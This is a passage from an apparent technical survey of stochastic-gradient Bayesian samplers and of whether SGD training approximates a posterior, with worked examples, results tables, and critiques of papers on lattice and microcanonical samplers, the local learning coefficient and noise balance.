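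When the gradient comes from a minibatch, its noise counts towards the total that $D$ prescribes. A sampler that knows $C$ can therefore inject less. For SGLD, this means replacing the injected covariance $\varepsilon I$ by

$$\varepsilon I-\frac{\varepsilon^2N^2}{4B}\,\hat C,$$

where $\hat C$ is an estimate of $C$. The result is a valid covariance only if $\alpha\le1$, so in the regression $\varepsilon$ can be at most 0.0000025. At that step size, the minibatch supplies all the noise in the steep direction and the sampler injects almost the full amount in the flat one.

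Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Tianqi Chen, Emily Fox and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2014, does the same with momentum. Minibatch noise keeps adding energy to the parameters' velocity, which on its own would distort the stationary distribution, so the method adds friction to remove that energy. With friction coefficient $a$ and step size $s$, the velocity should receive noise of covariance $2saI$ at every step. Minibatch noise already contributes $\frac{s^2N^2}{B}C$, so the method subtracts an estimate of this from the covariance of the noise it injects.

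But Franzese, Milios and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Bayesian Sampling Method Based on Stochastic Gradient Descent Isotropization*, point out that the method is meant to avoid estimating $C$, which takes a lot of computation. Its users instead choose the friction themselves and take small steps to make the minibatch noise negligible. The small steps make the sampler very slow, so in practice the method has much the same problem as SGLD.

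Sungjin Ahn and colleagues took a different route in 2012 with stochastic gradient Fisher scoring, which uses $C$ to change the steps themselves. The update multiplies the gradient by $\varepsilon P$ and adds noise of covariance $\varepsilon PEP$, with $E$ chosen by the user. Repeating the calculation for the stationary covariance shows that it equals the posterior's if

$$P=\frac2N\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{B}\,C+E\right)^{-1}.$$

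With $E=0$ this is the optimal preconditioner for constant-rate SGD. A non-zero $E$ keeps the matrix invertible when $C$ has directions with no noise, as it usually does in a large network. In those directions Fisher scoring becomes ordinary Langevin dynamics.

The method is exact only where $C$ is constant. If $C$ varies, the update also needs the term $\Gamma$. Samplers that include $\Gamma$ usually have "Riemannian" in their name. They work only where someone can derive $\Gamma$ by hand because, as Franzese and colleagues note, there is no clear way to estimate it.

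Franzese and colleagues instead add noise to the minibatch noise until the total is isotropic within each layer. The learning rate for a layer is the inverse of the total noise level, and both stay fixed during the run. $C$ may change with the parameters as long as the injected noise changes to compensate, and $\Gamma$ is unnecessary because the total is constant. They choose the lowest total that is at least as large as the minibatch noise everywhere, because a higher total would require smaller steps. For the regression, this is equivalent to SGLD with subtraction at $\alpha=1$.

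The next table compares these methods on the regression. It ignores the small error from finite steps.

| Sampler | Steep variance ÷ posterior | Flat variance ÷ posterior | Passes to forget the flat weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD, $\varepsilon=0.0000025$ | 2.0 | 1.01 | 50 |
| The same, subtracting $C$ exactly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50 |
| Fisher scoring, $E=0$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Subtracting only the diagonal of $C$, inputs rotated by 45° | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50 |

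Subtraction and isotropic noise remove the bias, but the sampler still moves through an elongated valley in small steps, with the same step size in every direction. Only preconditioning also makes the sampling faster, here by a factor of 100. This assumes that the exact $C$ is known.

### The cost of knowing $C$

For a network as large as VGG-11, $C$ has roughly $10^{14}$ entries, and computing with it is harder than storing it. Injecting noise with a given covariance requires a square root of the matrix, and Franzese and colleagues say this computation scales as the cube of the number of parameters. $C$ also has to be estimated from noisy gradients, possibly repeatedly as the parameters move.

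Practical versions therefore keep only the diagonal, which takes a few operations per parameter, a negligible amount next to computing the gradient. This can fail when the inputs are rotated, as in the last row of the table. As with the diagonal preconditioner, the diagonal then doesn't capture the anisotropy, so subtracting it removes the same amount of noise from both directions of the valley. That is too little in the steep direction, and it halves the variance in the flat one, where SGLD was almost exactly right.

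The practical version of the isotropic method makes this approximation and adds another. It sets each layer's noise level to the sum of its weights' gradient noise variances, so the level is at least as high as any single weight's variance. But in a layer of a thousand equally noisy weights, the noise level is a thousand times higher than the diagonal version needs, and the learning rate is a thousand times lower. Franzese and colleagues could test the method on networks only through its predictions, and they warn that good predictions don't show that a sampler is close to the posterior.

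One can also leave $C$ alone and restore the accept/reject test. *JaxSGMC* (Thaler, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024), a software library for these samplers, includes two methods that take many minibatch steps and then accept or reject them all together, using a single evaluation of the full loss. This removes the fixed-step bias completely, but each failed test discards many steps, and in large networks the test may fail nearly every time.

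### A sampler that moves on a lattice

Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, get the effect of a diagonal correction without estimating anything. Their sampler moves every parameter by exactly $\sqrt\varepsilon$ at each step, either up or down. The gradient affects only the odds. For parameter $i$, the probability of moving up is

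$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\sqrt\varepsilon}{2}\,N g_{t,i}\right),$$

so the average move is $-\frac\varepsilon2Ng_{t,i}$, the same as in SGLD.

The squared move is always $\varepsilon$, however noisy the gradient is, so minibatch noise can't inflate the step variance of any single parameter. It can still correlate the moves of different parameters, so it remains in the off-diagonal entries of the step covariance. The lattice sampler is in effect SGLD with the diagonal of the noise covariance subtracted exactly. In the rotated regression it should produce the variances in the last row of the table, apart from the effect of clipping. The formula gives a valid probability only if the gradient isn't too large, so the implementation clips larger values, which at that step size would affect about one gradient entry in six.

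Mensch and colleagues prove a bound on the error of averages over the samples. The part of the bound that comes from the covariance of the steps is never larger for the lattice sampler than for SGLD. The lattice sampler also reduces the total mismatch in the rotated regression by about 30%, but neither result means that every direction improves.

They tested the sampler on a linear regression with 1,000 examples and 20 weights, whose exact posterior is known. The table gives the KL divergence from the posterior at the larger of their two starting step sizes. For comparison, they ran a version of SGLD that clips each entry of the gradient step. Even a perfect sampler would score about 0.055, because the number of samples is limited.

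| Batch size | SGLD | Clipped SGLD | Lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19.9 | 18.2 | 6.1 |
| 32 | 2.44 | 3.54 | 0.73 |
| 128 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.060 | 0.058 |

The lattice sampler does about as well as SGLD with twice the batch size. If the inputs in this test were independent, $C$ was nearly diagonal, which is the most favourable case for the method.

A logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases gave a less clear result. With one example per batch and the largest step size, SGLD diverged, while the lattice sampler was stable but still far from the posterior, with a divergence of 8.4. At a step size ten times smaller, SGLD was better for every batch size from 8 upwards (0.50 against 0.94 for a batch of 16, for example), so Mensch and colleagues' claim that their sampler consistently did better is too strong. Many features in this data set are strongly correlated,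 such as the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei. This gives $C$ large off-diagonal entries, which may explain the result.

The evidence for the lattice sampler's robustness is strongest when the noise has very heavy tails. Mensch and colleagues added $\alpha$-stable noise with a tail index of 1.5 to the exact gradient of a one-parameter target with several peaks. SGLD failed quickly as they raised the noise level. The lattice sampler kept sampling from roughly the right distribution, because no gradient, however extreme, can move a parameter by more than $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Clipped SGLD also stayed stable but matched the target less closely.

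### Microcanonical samplers

All the samplers above treat minibatch noise as a nuisance or as part of a fixed budget. For a newer family it looked as if the noise might do no harm at all. In microcanonical Langevin dynamics, the parameters move at constant speed and only the direction of travel $u$ changes:

$$d\theta=u\,dt,\qquad du=(I-uu^{\top})\left(-\frac{N\nabla L}{d-1}\,dt+\nu\,dW\right).$$

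Here $d$ is the number of parameters, and the factor $I-uu^{\top}$ removes any component that would change the speed. Jakob Robnik and Uroš Seljak showed that the posterior stays the stationary distribution for any noise strength $\nu$, without friction to balance the noise. Minibatch noise could then replace the injected noise.

Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, show that microcanonical Langevin dynamics with minibatch gradients samples from the posterior, whatever the strength of the noise, if the noise is isotropic and the steps are very small. They prove that if the noise is anisotropic, any stationary distribution differs from the posterior.

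Two parameters are enough to see why. Noise along one axis turns a velocity that points across the axis, but has no effect on one that points along it. Suppose that the posterior is flat and the noise variance is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The velocity then turns a hundred times more slowly when it points along the first axis than when it points along the second, and ends up a hundred times more likely to point that way. The sampler keeps running back and forth in the noisy direction. (The proof rests on a drift term that appears only under anisotropic noise. In principle the changed diffusion could cancel it, but this example shows that it doesn't.)

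Sommer and colleagues propose rescaling the parameters to make the noise isotropic. Exact rescaling requires factorising $C$, so they use the diagonal and estimate it with moving averages of the gradient and its variance. To measure the bias, they ran the samplers on ten-dimensional targets with known moments and added Gaussian noise stronger than the gradient. Their score is the squared error in the average of $\theta^2$, divided by the variance of $\theta^2$. The table shows results for a Gaussian with very uneven variances, on which the microcanonical sampler scores 0.0001 with exact gradients.

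| Noise | Microcanonical | With diagonal preconditioner | SGLD | Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.033 | 0.095 |
| Uneven between parameters | 0.245 | 0.038 | 0.184 | 0.186 |
| The same, randomly rotated | 0.502 | 0.055 | 0.189 | 0.235 |
| Rotated, varying with position | 0.157 | 0.093 | 0.328 | 0.331 |

The plain microcanonical sampler is ten times better than SGLD when the noise is isotropic, but worse when the noise is correlated. In the correlated case, its error in the average of $\theta^2$ is about 0.7 standard deviations. SGLD is less affected because it adds its own isotropic noise, which dilutes the minibatch noise, but its score still gets about six times worse, as expected from its covariance equation.

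I am surprised that the diagonal preconditioner reduces the bias ninefold when the noise is rotated, because a diagonal matrix can't remove correlations. A random rotation in ten dimensions leaves the diagonal somewhat uneven, but I would not expect correcting that to help so much.

The score of 0.502 has a standard error of 0.194, which may account for part of the gap. On two other targets the preconditioner again reduced the bias under uneven and correlated noise, but on one of them it made no difference when the noise varied with position (0.052 against 0.048).

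The theorem treats minibatch noise as Brownian motion, which is valid only in the limit of small steps. For finite steps, Sommer and colleagues sketch an argument that the leading part of the bias depends only on the covariance of the noise. The spiked example of Paulin and Whalley doesn't contradict this, because it uses a different noise distribution for each step size, while the argument keeps the distribution fixed as the steps shrink. In Sommer and colleagues' tests, preconditioning still worked when the noise was moderately non-Gaussian but got worse when it was strongly non-Gaussian.

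Removing the anisotropy wasn't enough for larger networks. On a residual network with 428,000 parameters, both the plain and the preconditioned sampler diverged at every step size that Sommer and colleagues tried. They fixed this with a safeguard based on energy. The exact dynamics conserve energy, so any change in it measures the numerical error of a step. The sampler undoes a step if its error is above the 98th percentile of recent errors, and it adjusts the step size to keep errors within their typical range. But a fixed cut-off lacks the guarantee of a Metropolis–Hastings test, and it adds its own bias, which the theorem doesn't cover.

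## Does ordinary neural network training sample from a posterior?

The samplers in the last section change SGD so that it approximates a posterior. Some researchers argue that ordinary training already approximates one without any change. Their arguments concern three different claims:

- Networks that start from random weights end up computing each function about as often as a Bayesian posterior would produce it.
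- Late in training, SGD's iterates spread out around a single minimum in the same way as the posterior does there.
- A long run of SGD visits every region of parameter space, including other minima, as often as the posterior would.

Many parameter settings compute the same function, so the claim about functions can be true even if both claims about parameters are false.

### How often training finds each function

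Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the claim about functions. For their main task, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell odd from even. They defined a function by its answers on 100 fixed test images, which gives $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions.

To estimate how often SGD finds each function, they trained the network a million times from different random weights, stopped each run at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy, and counted how often each function appeared. To sample from the posterior, they relied on a very wide network with random weights behaving like a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the outputs on any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Under squared loss, the Gaussian process posterior has an exact formula,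 so they could draw a million functions from it directly.

The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each sample, and each one's probability typically differed between the samples by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Convolutional and recurrent networks, other data sets and other optimisers gave similar results, although the match was looser under cross-entropy, for which the posterior has to be approximated.

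The agreement is less remarkable than the figure of $10^{30}$ suggests, because Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images are nearly independent. The probability of a function is then roughly a product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. So the two methods agree on how often a network misclassifies each image, which for most images is almost never.

A harder test gave a much worse match. With random labels on 20% of the training images and a test set of 50, the average error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the training runs. Mingard and colleagues explain this by the size of the regions of parameter space that produce each function. On clean data these sizes differ by many orders of magnitude, so the number of starting points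 that lead to each function should differ similarly. Random labels make the sizes more equal, so other features of training matter more.

The noise scale also affected test error. With Adam and cross-entropy, test error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% when the batch size increased from 32 to 512, and quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 reduced it to 2.14%. A posterior does not depend on batch size, so these differences are small departures from it.

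None of this depends on a stationary distribution, because each run stopped as soon as it fitted the training data. Gradient noise may not be necessary either. Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps and no minibatch noise. Its average error was 1.69%, but the functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. They concluded that trained networks generalise mainly because of their architecture, not SGD. That seems right for this task, but the experiments are too easy to show that it holds for larger ones.

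### The wrong shape at small scales

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think the much stronger claim that training samples parameters from the posterior is probably false for real networks. Their toy example is a quadratic loss with no gradient noise, where only the starting weights are random.

Suppose the loss has curvatures of 1 and 0.01 in two directions, and the starting weights have variance 1 in both. After 500 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, the variance between runs is about 0.00005 in the steep direction and 0.9 in the flat one, a ratio of 20,000. If the data dominated the posterior, its ratio would be 100. Longer training widens this mismatch. Isotropic noise would eventually correct the shape of the distribution, but minibatch noise wouldn't, because it is stronger in steep directions,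 as in the quadratic case that Mandt and colleagues solved.

Scherlis and Belrose therefore prefer a weaker hypothesis, that the posterior describes only how often training ends in each basin, not where within it. To study this, they estimated how much of the distribution of starting weights lies near a trained network. They moved away from the network in random directions until its outputs changed by a fixed small amount, and calculated a volume from the distances. They compared ordinary training of a 3.4-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 with training that also rewarded errors on held-out images. The second network fitted its training data but generalised worse, and its volume was smaller.

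This supports the idea that solutions that generalise badly take up less space. It doesn't test how often ordinary training reaches them, since the extra reward pushed the network towards them. Scherlis and Belrose say that more research is needed to confirm or refute any particular version of the hypothesis.

### Degenerate minima and the local learning coefficient

The loss in the quadratic example has positive curvature in every direction, but a neural network's loss doesn't. A minimum is degenerate if the Hessian $H$ has at least one zero eigenvalue there. The Gaussian approximation to the posterior, which has covariance $H^{-1}/N$, is undefined at such a minimum because $H$ has no inverse.

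Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures volume instead of curvature. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the parameters near a minimum $\theta^*$ whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\epsilon$,

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac1\epsilon\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. A smaller $\lambda$ means that more parameter settings have nearly the minimum loss.

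| Loss near the minimum | $V(\epsilon)$ is proportional to | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | $\epsilon$ | 1 |
| $w_1^2$, with $w_2$ free | $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | $\epsilon^{1/2}\ln(1/\epsilon)$ | 1/2 |

With $d$ parameters and positive curvature in every direction, $\lambda=d/2$. Each completely flat direction lowers it by a half, and each direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power lowers it by a quarter. Counting the Hessian's zero eigenvalues doesn't distinguish these cases, as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) points out. Smooth changes of coordinates don't affect $\lambda$, so rescaling the weights of a ReLU unit leaves it the same, whereas it can change the usual measures of sharpness.

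Apart from logarithmic factors, the posterior probability of a region around $\theta^*$ is proportional to $e^{-NL(\theta^*)}N^{-\lambda}$. With 50,000 examples, lowering $\lambda$ by 10 outweighs an increase in training loss of up to 0.0022. Among minima with equal loss, the posterior concentrates on the most degenerate one, the one with the lowest $\lambda$, as the number of examples grows.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed a way to estimate $\lambda$ with SGLD. The sampler starts at $\theta^*$, and an extra term pulls it back so that it stays nearby. It runs at temperature $\ln N/N$, which is higher than the posterior's $1/N$, and the estimate is

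$$\hat\lambda=\frac{N}{\ln N}\Big(\mathbb{E}[L(\theta)]-L(\theta^*)\Big),$$

where the expectation is over the samples. It works because at temperature $T$ a direction in which the loss rises as $w^{2k}$ adds $T/2k$ to the average loss. Dividing by $T$ leaves $1/2k$, which is that direction's contribution to $\lambda$.

Minibatch noise biases the estimate, as it does any use of SGLD, but the higher temperature makes the bias smaller. In the regression with two inputs, 1,000 examples and the largest step size from the last section, ordinary SGLD gave three times the correct excess loss. At temperature $\ln N/N$, the excess is about 4% too high. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) found another limit of the method, which gave a stable value for a small network as a whole and for one block of its weights, but a negative value for a single unused unit. The true coefficient can't be negative, so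 the sampler must have found points with a lower loss than its starting point.

All these results about the posterior are exact for Bayesian learning, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) emphasises that they do not apply directly to SGD. Connecting the two requires a theory of how SGD moves near degenerate minima.

### Late training as diffusion in a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) offer such a theory in *Almost Bayesian*. They compare the parameters late in training to a particle diffusing through soil, with the regions of low loss as the pores. The distance a particle diffuses grows as the square root of time in open space, but dead ends and narrow channels in a porous medium slow this growth to $t^{1/d_w}$, with $d_w>2$.

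Their formula for the exponent is $d_w=2\lambda/d_s$, where $\lambda$ describes how much low-loss volume there is and $d_s$, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly the diffusion explores it. At a length scale $\xi$, the effective diffusion coefficient is then $D_\xi=\xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s}$. If $D_\xi$ is constant over a region, the parameters reach a steady state there, and the friction constant in their equation is 1, then the density in that region is proportional to $\exp(-L/D_\xi)$. The posterior with a flat prior is proportional to $\exp(-NL)$, so the SGD density is a tempered version of this posterior, with a different temperature. That temperature depends on $\lambda$ and $d_s$, which express how accessible the region is to SGD.

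The weakest step is replacing the anisotropic noise with a single number. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that the noise covariance is $\frac{\eta}{B}H$ and prove that, for small enough $\eta/B$, it comes arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity matrix, but only because both matrices shrink towards zero. In the regression with two inputs, the noise is equally uneven at every value of $\eta/B$, so the cloud of iterates stays round, while a tempered posterior would be long and thin. The derivation therefore doesn't establish that SGD samples from a tempered posterior, even near a single quadratic minimum.

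The experiments support parts of this account. In three small language models, a power law in time fitted the distance the weights moved with $r^2=0.98$. The distance grew as about the cube root of time in two of them and almost as the square root in the third. However, the spectral dimension in these tests is calculated from the fitted exponent and $\lambda$, so checking that $d_s\le\lambda$ only tests whether the distance grows no faster than the square root of time. Weights held in an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum would also pass. The estimates of $\lambda$ are probably too low, because the sampler ran for only 400 steps with no warm-up, and at the settings used the pull towards the starting point would need about 2,000 steps to balance the noise.

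To test the posterior itself, they trained 500 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units, to classify points from two interleaved half-moons. They clustered the solutions and compared each cluster's share under SGD with its share under SGLD, their approximation to the posterior. SGD favoured one cluster. After tempering with $\xi=0.5$, the shares almost agreed, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

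This is weak evidence for the claim about parameters near one minimum, because it compares only the shares of whole clusters, not the distribution within them. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose $\xi$ by how well the theory fitted the SGD solutions, and they started the SGLD chains from those solutions. They also write that $D_\xi$ is higher where $\lambda$ is small, but at $\xi=0.5$ their formula gives the opposite.

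### Getting stuck along degenerate directions

SGD needs noise to diffuse, and it may have none in the directions that matter most here. Corlouer and Macé studied this in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, using models of the form $f(x)=Q(w)\,x$, where $Q$ is a polynomial in one or two weights. The labels are pure noise, so the loss above its minimum is proportional to $Q(w)^2$. They compared thousands of SGD runs with the posterior on four losses, where $a$ is a constant.

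| Loss | Where the posterior concentrates | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|
| $(w+a)^2(w-a)^4$ | At $w=a$ | Almost every run crossed to $w=a$ |
| $(w+a)^4(w-a)^6$ | At $w=a$ | No run crossed from $-a$ to $a$ |
| $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2\,w_1^2$ | At the origin | Drifted slowly along the line $w_1=0$ to the origin |
| $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2\,w_1^4$ | At the origin | Stopped on the line $w_1=0$ |

The last two losses have the same line of minima and no barrier along it. Under squared loss, each example's gradient is its error times its input times $\nabla Q$. In the third row, $\nabla Q$ on the line points across it with length $w_2^2$, so the noise keeps pushing the weights off the line. This causes the valley-floor drift described earlier, here towards the origin. The valley's curvature is proportional to $w_2^4$, so the drift is proportional to $w_2^3$, and each halving of the distance to the origin takes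 four times as long as the one before. In the fourth row, $\nabla Q$ is zero everywhere on the line, so there is no noise and the weights stay where they are.

The contrast with the posterior is real, but it appears more slowly as the data grows than the table suggests. In the second row, the values of $\lambda$ are 1/4 and 1/6, so a thousand times more data increases the posterior weight on $w=a$, relative to the other minimum, by a factor of only 1.8. In the fourth row, $\lambda$ is 1/4 everywhere on the line, including the origin. Only the multiplicity is higher at the origin, so the posterior concentrates there logarithmically slowly. Corlouer and Macé call the origin more degenerate in terms of $\lambda$, which is incorrect for this loss.

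*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) describes how parameters move along sets of minima when isotropic noise is injected. They drift towards the more degenerate parts, and the drift strengthens as they approach. Langevin dynamics therefore moves towards the points where the posterior concentrates, even when SGD can't move.

These are toy models with one or two weights, and Corlouer and Macé stress that real networks may differ. In a large network, every minimum is likely to have some steep directions that SGD can use. But the toy models show that SGD doesn't always reach the most degenerate minimum, even when no barrier blocks its path.

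### Collapse onto a balanced set

Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved a model in which SGD with persistent noise has a stationary distribution that is very far from any posterior. In its simplest form it is the earlier model with two weights, now with an input $x$ and loss $(uvx-y)^2$, so rescaling $u$ and $v$ in opposite ways still leaves the loss unchanged. They show that the imbalance follows

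$$\frac{d}{dt}(u^2-v^2)=-\frac{\eta}{B}\,C_0\,(u^2-v^2),$$

where $C_0$ is the variance of the derivative of the single-example loss with respect to $uv$. This equation has no random term, so the imbalance simply decays, as before, and in the long run the parameters satisfy $u^2=v^2$ exactly.

The condition $u^2=v^2$ describes two lines in the plane. The posterior has positive density over the whole plane, so it assigns zero probability to the lines, which have zero area, while SGD assigns zero probability to everything else. The KL divergence is therefore infinite in both directions, whatever the learning rate. In a simulation, $u^2-v^2$ went to zero under SGD, while with isotropic Gaussian noise the weights kept spreading along the directions that leave $uv$ unchanged.

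The infinite value overstates the practical difference, because the collapse itself doesn't change any predictions. Predictions depend only on the distribution of $uv$. Suppose $x$ is standard normal and $y$ is $x$ plus noise of variance 1. When the noise scale $\eta/B$ is small, linearising the equation for $uv$ gives a variance of about $2\eta/B$. The posterior variance with $N$ examples is about $1/N$, so the two variances roughly match when $\eta/B = 1/(2N)$, although the distributions of the weights remain infinitely far apart.

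With more noise, the predictions also differ from the posterior's. The most likely value of $uv$ is about $1-3\eta/B$ instead of 1. Once $\eta/B$ exceeds the ratio of the mean of $xy$ to its variance, which is 1/3 here, both weights collapse to zero and the model learns nothing.

Related forms of collapse occur in larger models. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, found that gradient noise draws networks towards simpler subnetworks with fewer independent parameters. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that the noise causes a systematic drift along degenerate directions for a broad class of symmetries. However, exact balance is a property of the solved model. When Ziyin, Li and Ueda trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden units, the sizes of its two layers became only approximately equal.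 The infinite divergence is therefore proved only for the solved model.

### Whether the two results conflict

Hennick and De Baerdemacker predict a tempered posterior, while Ziyin, Li and Ueda predict an infinite divergence from the posterior. These predictions conflict as statements about the long-run distribution of the weights. The loss is constant along a rescaling direction, so the formula $\exp(-L/D_\xi)$ gives equal density to all points along it, whereas under the exact noise the weights concentrate at one balanced point. The ReLU networks in the half-moon experiment have this rescaling symmetry in every hidden unit, so both theories apply to them. The predictions differ because the formula replaces the noise covariance with a single number.

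The experiments don't conflict, because the half-moon runs were far too short for the collapse to show. They took 800 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128. The imbalance of a unit shrinks by a fraction of about $\eta^2C_0/B$ per step, which adds up to less than 0.1% over the run if $C_0$ is around 1. Grouping solutions into clusters can also make a divergence finite when it is infinite for the weights themselves, because the clusters ignore where the weights lie within them.

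The runs were probably too short to reach a steady state as well. Along directions with curvature below about 0.1, the weights take over 1,000 steps to lose their dependence on their starting values. The cluster shares therefore depend partly on the random starting weights, as in the experiments of Mingard and colleagues. Agreement between the shares may be further evidence for the claim about functions, but we can infer little from it about a stationary distribution.

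Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that a steady state might not exist and that label noise could keep the parameters circulating, as in the currents described earlier. Ziyin, Li and Ueda's result also depends on the noise persisting, because the weights can stop before they are balanced if the noise dies out.

### Sampling from all the minima

The claim that one long run samples the whole posterior has even weaker support. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that a true posterior sample falls near each local minimum with probability proportional to the minimum's evidence, the total posterior weight around it. The same would hold for SGD only if its noise were constant and isotropic.

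With realistic noise, SGD can still have a long-run distribution over minima. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues show in *What is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* that it resembles a Gibbs distribution whose temperature is the step size. But its energy depends on the noise as well as the loss, so two minima with the same loss can have very different probabilities.

A training run is also far too short to reach the stationary distribution. A sampler would have to cross each barrier between valleys many times, but the networks that Yang and colleagues trained usually settled in one valley early on. Scherlis and Belrose make the same objection to SGLD, which has the right stationary distribution in principle but would take unrealistically long to reach it.

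### Langevin dynamics as a stand-in for SGD

Theorists often replace SGD with Langevin dynamics anyway, because the stationary distribution of Langevin dynamics is known. The porous-medium theory does this in effect by using a scalar diffusion coefficient. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) uses the same substitution to connect Bayesian results with training. Grokking is a network's sudden improvement on test data long after it has fitted its training data.

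Cullen and colleagues calculate $\lambda$ exactly for networks with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation. For addition modulo $p$ with $K$ hidden units, it is typically $K(3p-1)/2$ as long as the network isn't too wide. They interpret grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high $\lambda$ to a generalising one with a low $\lambda$, because the posterior gives more weight to solutions with a low $\lambda$. In their experiments, changes in the estimated $\lambda$ tracked the start of generalisation.

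Mandt and colleagues are cited to justify applying a Bayesian theory to SGD, on the grounds that Langevin dynamics or a tempered posterior often approximates SGD. But their analysis assumes a quadratic minimum with curvature in every direction, while $\lambda$ is meant to describe minima that lack curvature in some directions. The formulas for $\lambda$ don't depend on the approximation, because they describe the loss and not the optimiser. However, the explanation of why SGD moves to the solution with the lower $\lambda$ does depend on it. Cullen and colleagues partly avoid the problem by treating the timing of the move as an empirical question. Their analysis also includes a penalty on the size of the weights, which could move the parameters between solutions even without gradient noise.

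In deep linear networks, Corlouer and colleagues found that a model with the true, state-dependent noise described SGD's final distribution more accurately than one with constant isotropic noise (Langevin dynamics). For weights that are balanced between layers, they also worked out when the difference matters. If the labels are noisy, the strength of each learned feature has roughly a Gibbs distribution, so Langevin dynamics gives about the right form. If the labels are clean, each strength settles at a single value, and Langevin dynamics would wrongly predict a permanent spread around it.

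## How good the resulting uncertainty estimates are

For a large network, nobody can compare a sampler's output with the exact posterior, so most tests look at the predictions instead. To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, one averages the probabilities that $S$ sampled networks give:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,\theta_s).$$

Where the sampled networks disagree, their average prediction is less confident than each individual prediction. The usual alternative is a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of a few networks trained separately from different random starting weights, without any sampling.

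### Scoring a prediction

The log predictive density is the average, over the test examples, of the logarithm of the probability that the averaged prediction gives to the correct answer. Higher is better. The logarithm is taken after averaging the sampled networks' predictions, so one network's confident mistake lowers the score less than it would if the logarithms were averaged. For example, if three networks give the correct class 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, their average is 0.66 and its logarithm is −0.41, whereas the average of the three logarithms is −1.54.

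A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. To check this, one groups the test examples by confidence. Here is an example with 1,000 images:

| Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |

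Weighting each gap by its share of the images gives an expected calibration error of $0.6\times0.05+0.3\times0.05=0.045$. The model is somewhat overconfident. A low calibration error is not enough by itself, since a model that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10% has a calibration error of zero but is useless. The uniform model's log predictive density is −2.3, while a good classifier on CIFAR-10 reaches about −0.3.

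Other tests use unfamiliar inputs. One measures whether the model is less confident on kinds of images that were not in its training data. The score is the chance that the model is more confident on a random familiar image than on a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Another test measures accuracy on familiar kinds of images after adding blur, noise or other corruptions.

Poor scores may mean that minibatch noise has distorted the sampled distribution, which larger batches or a preconditioner should improve. The run may instead have been too short or stuck in one valley of the loss, in which case more steps or more starting points should help. If the prior or likelihood is wrong, even exact sampling would predict badly. A sampler can also get good scores without being close to the posterior.

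### SWAG

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, proposed a cheap way to get samples from an ordinary training run. Their method, SWAG, fits a Gaussian to the iterates of constant-rate SGD:

1. Train the network as usual, then continue SGD with a fairly high constant learning rate.
2. Once per epoch, update a running average of the weights, $\bar\theta$, and a running average of their squares. Together these give a variance for each weight, and the variances form a diagonal matrix $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$.
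3. Store how far the current weights are from the running average. Keep the last $K$ of these deviations as the columns of a matrix $D$.
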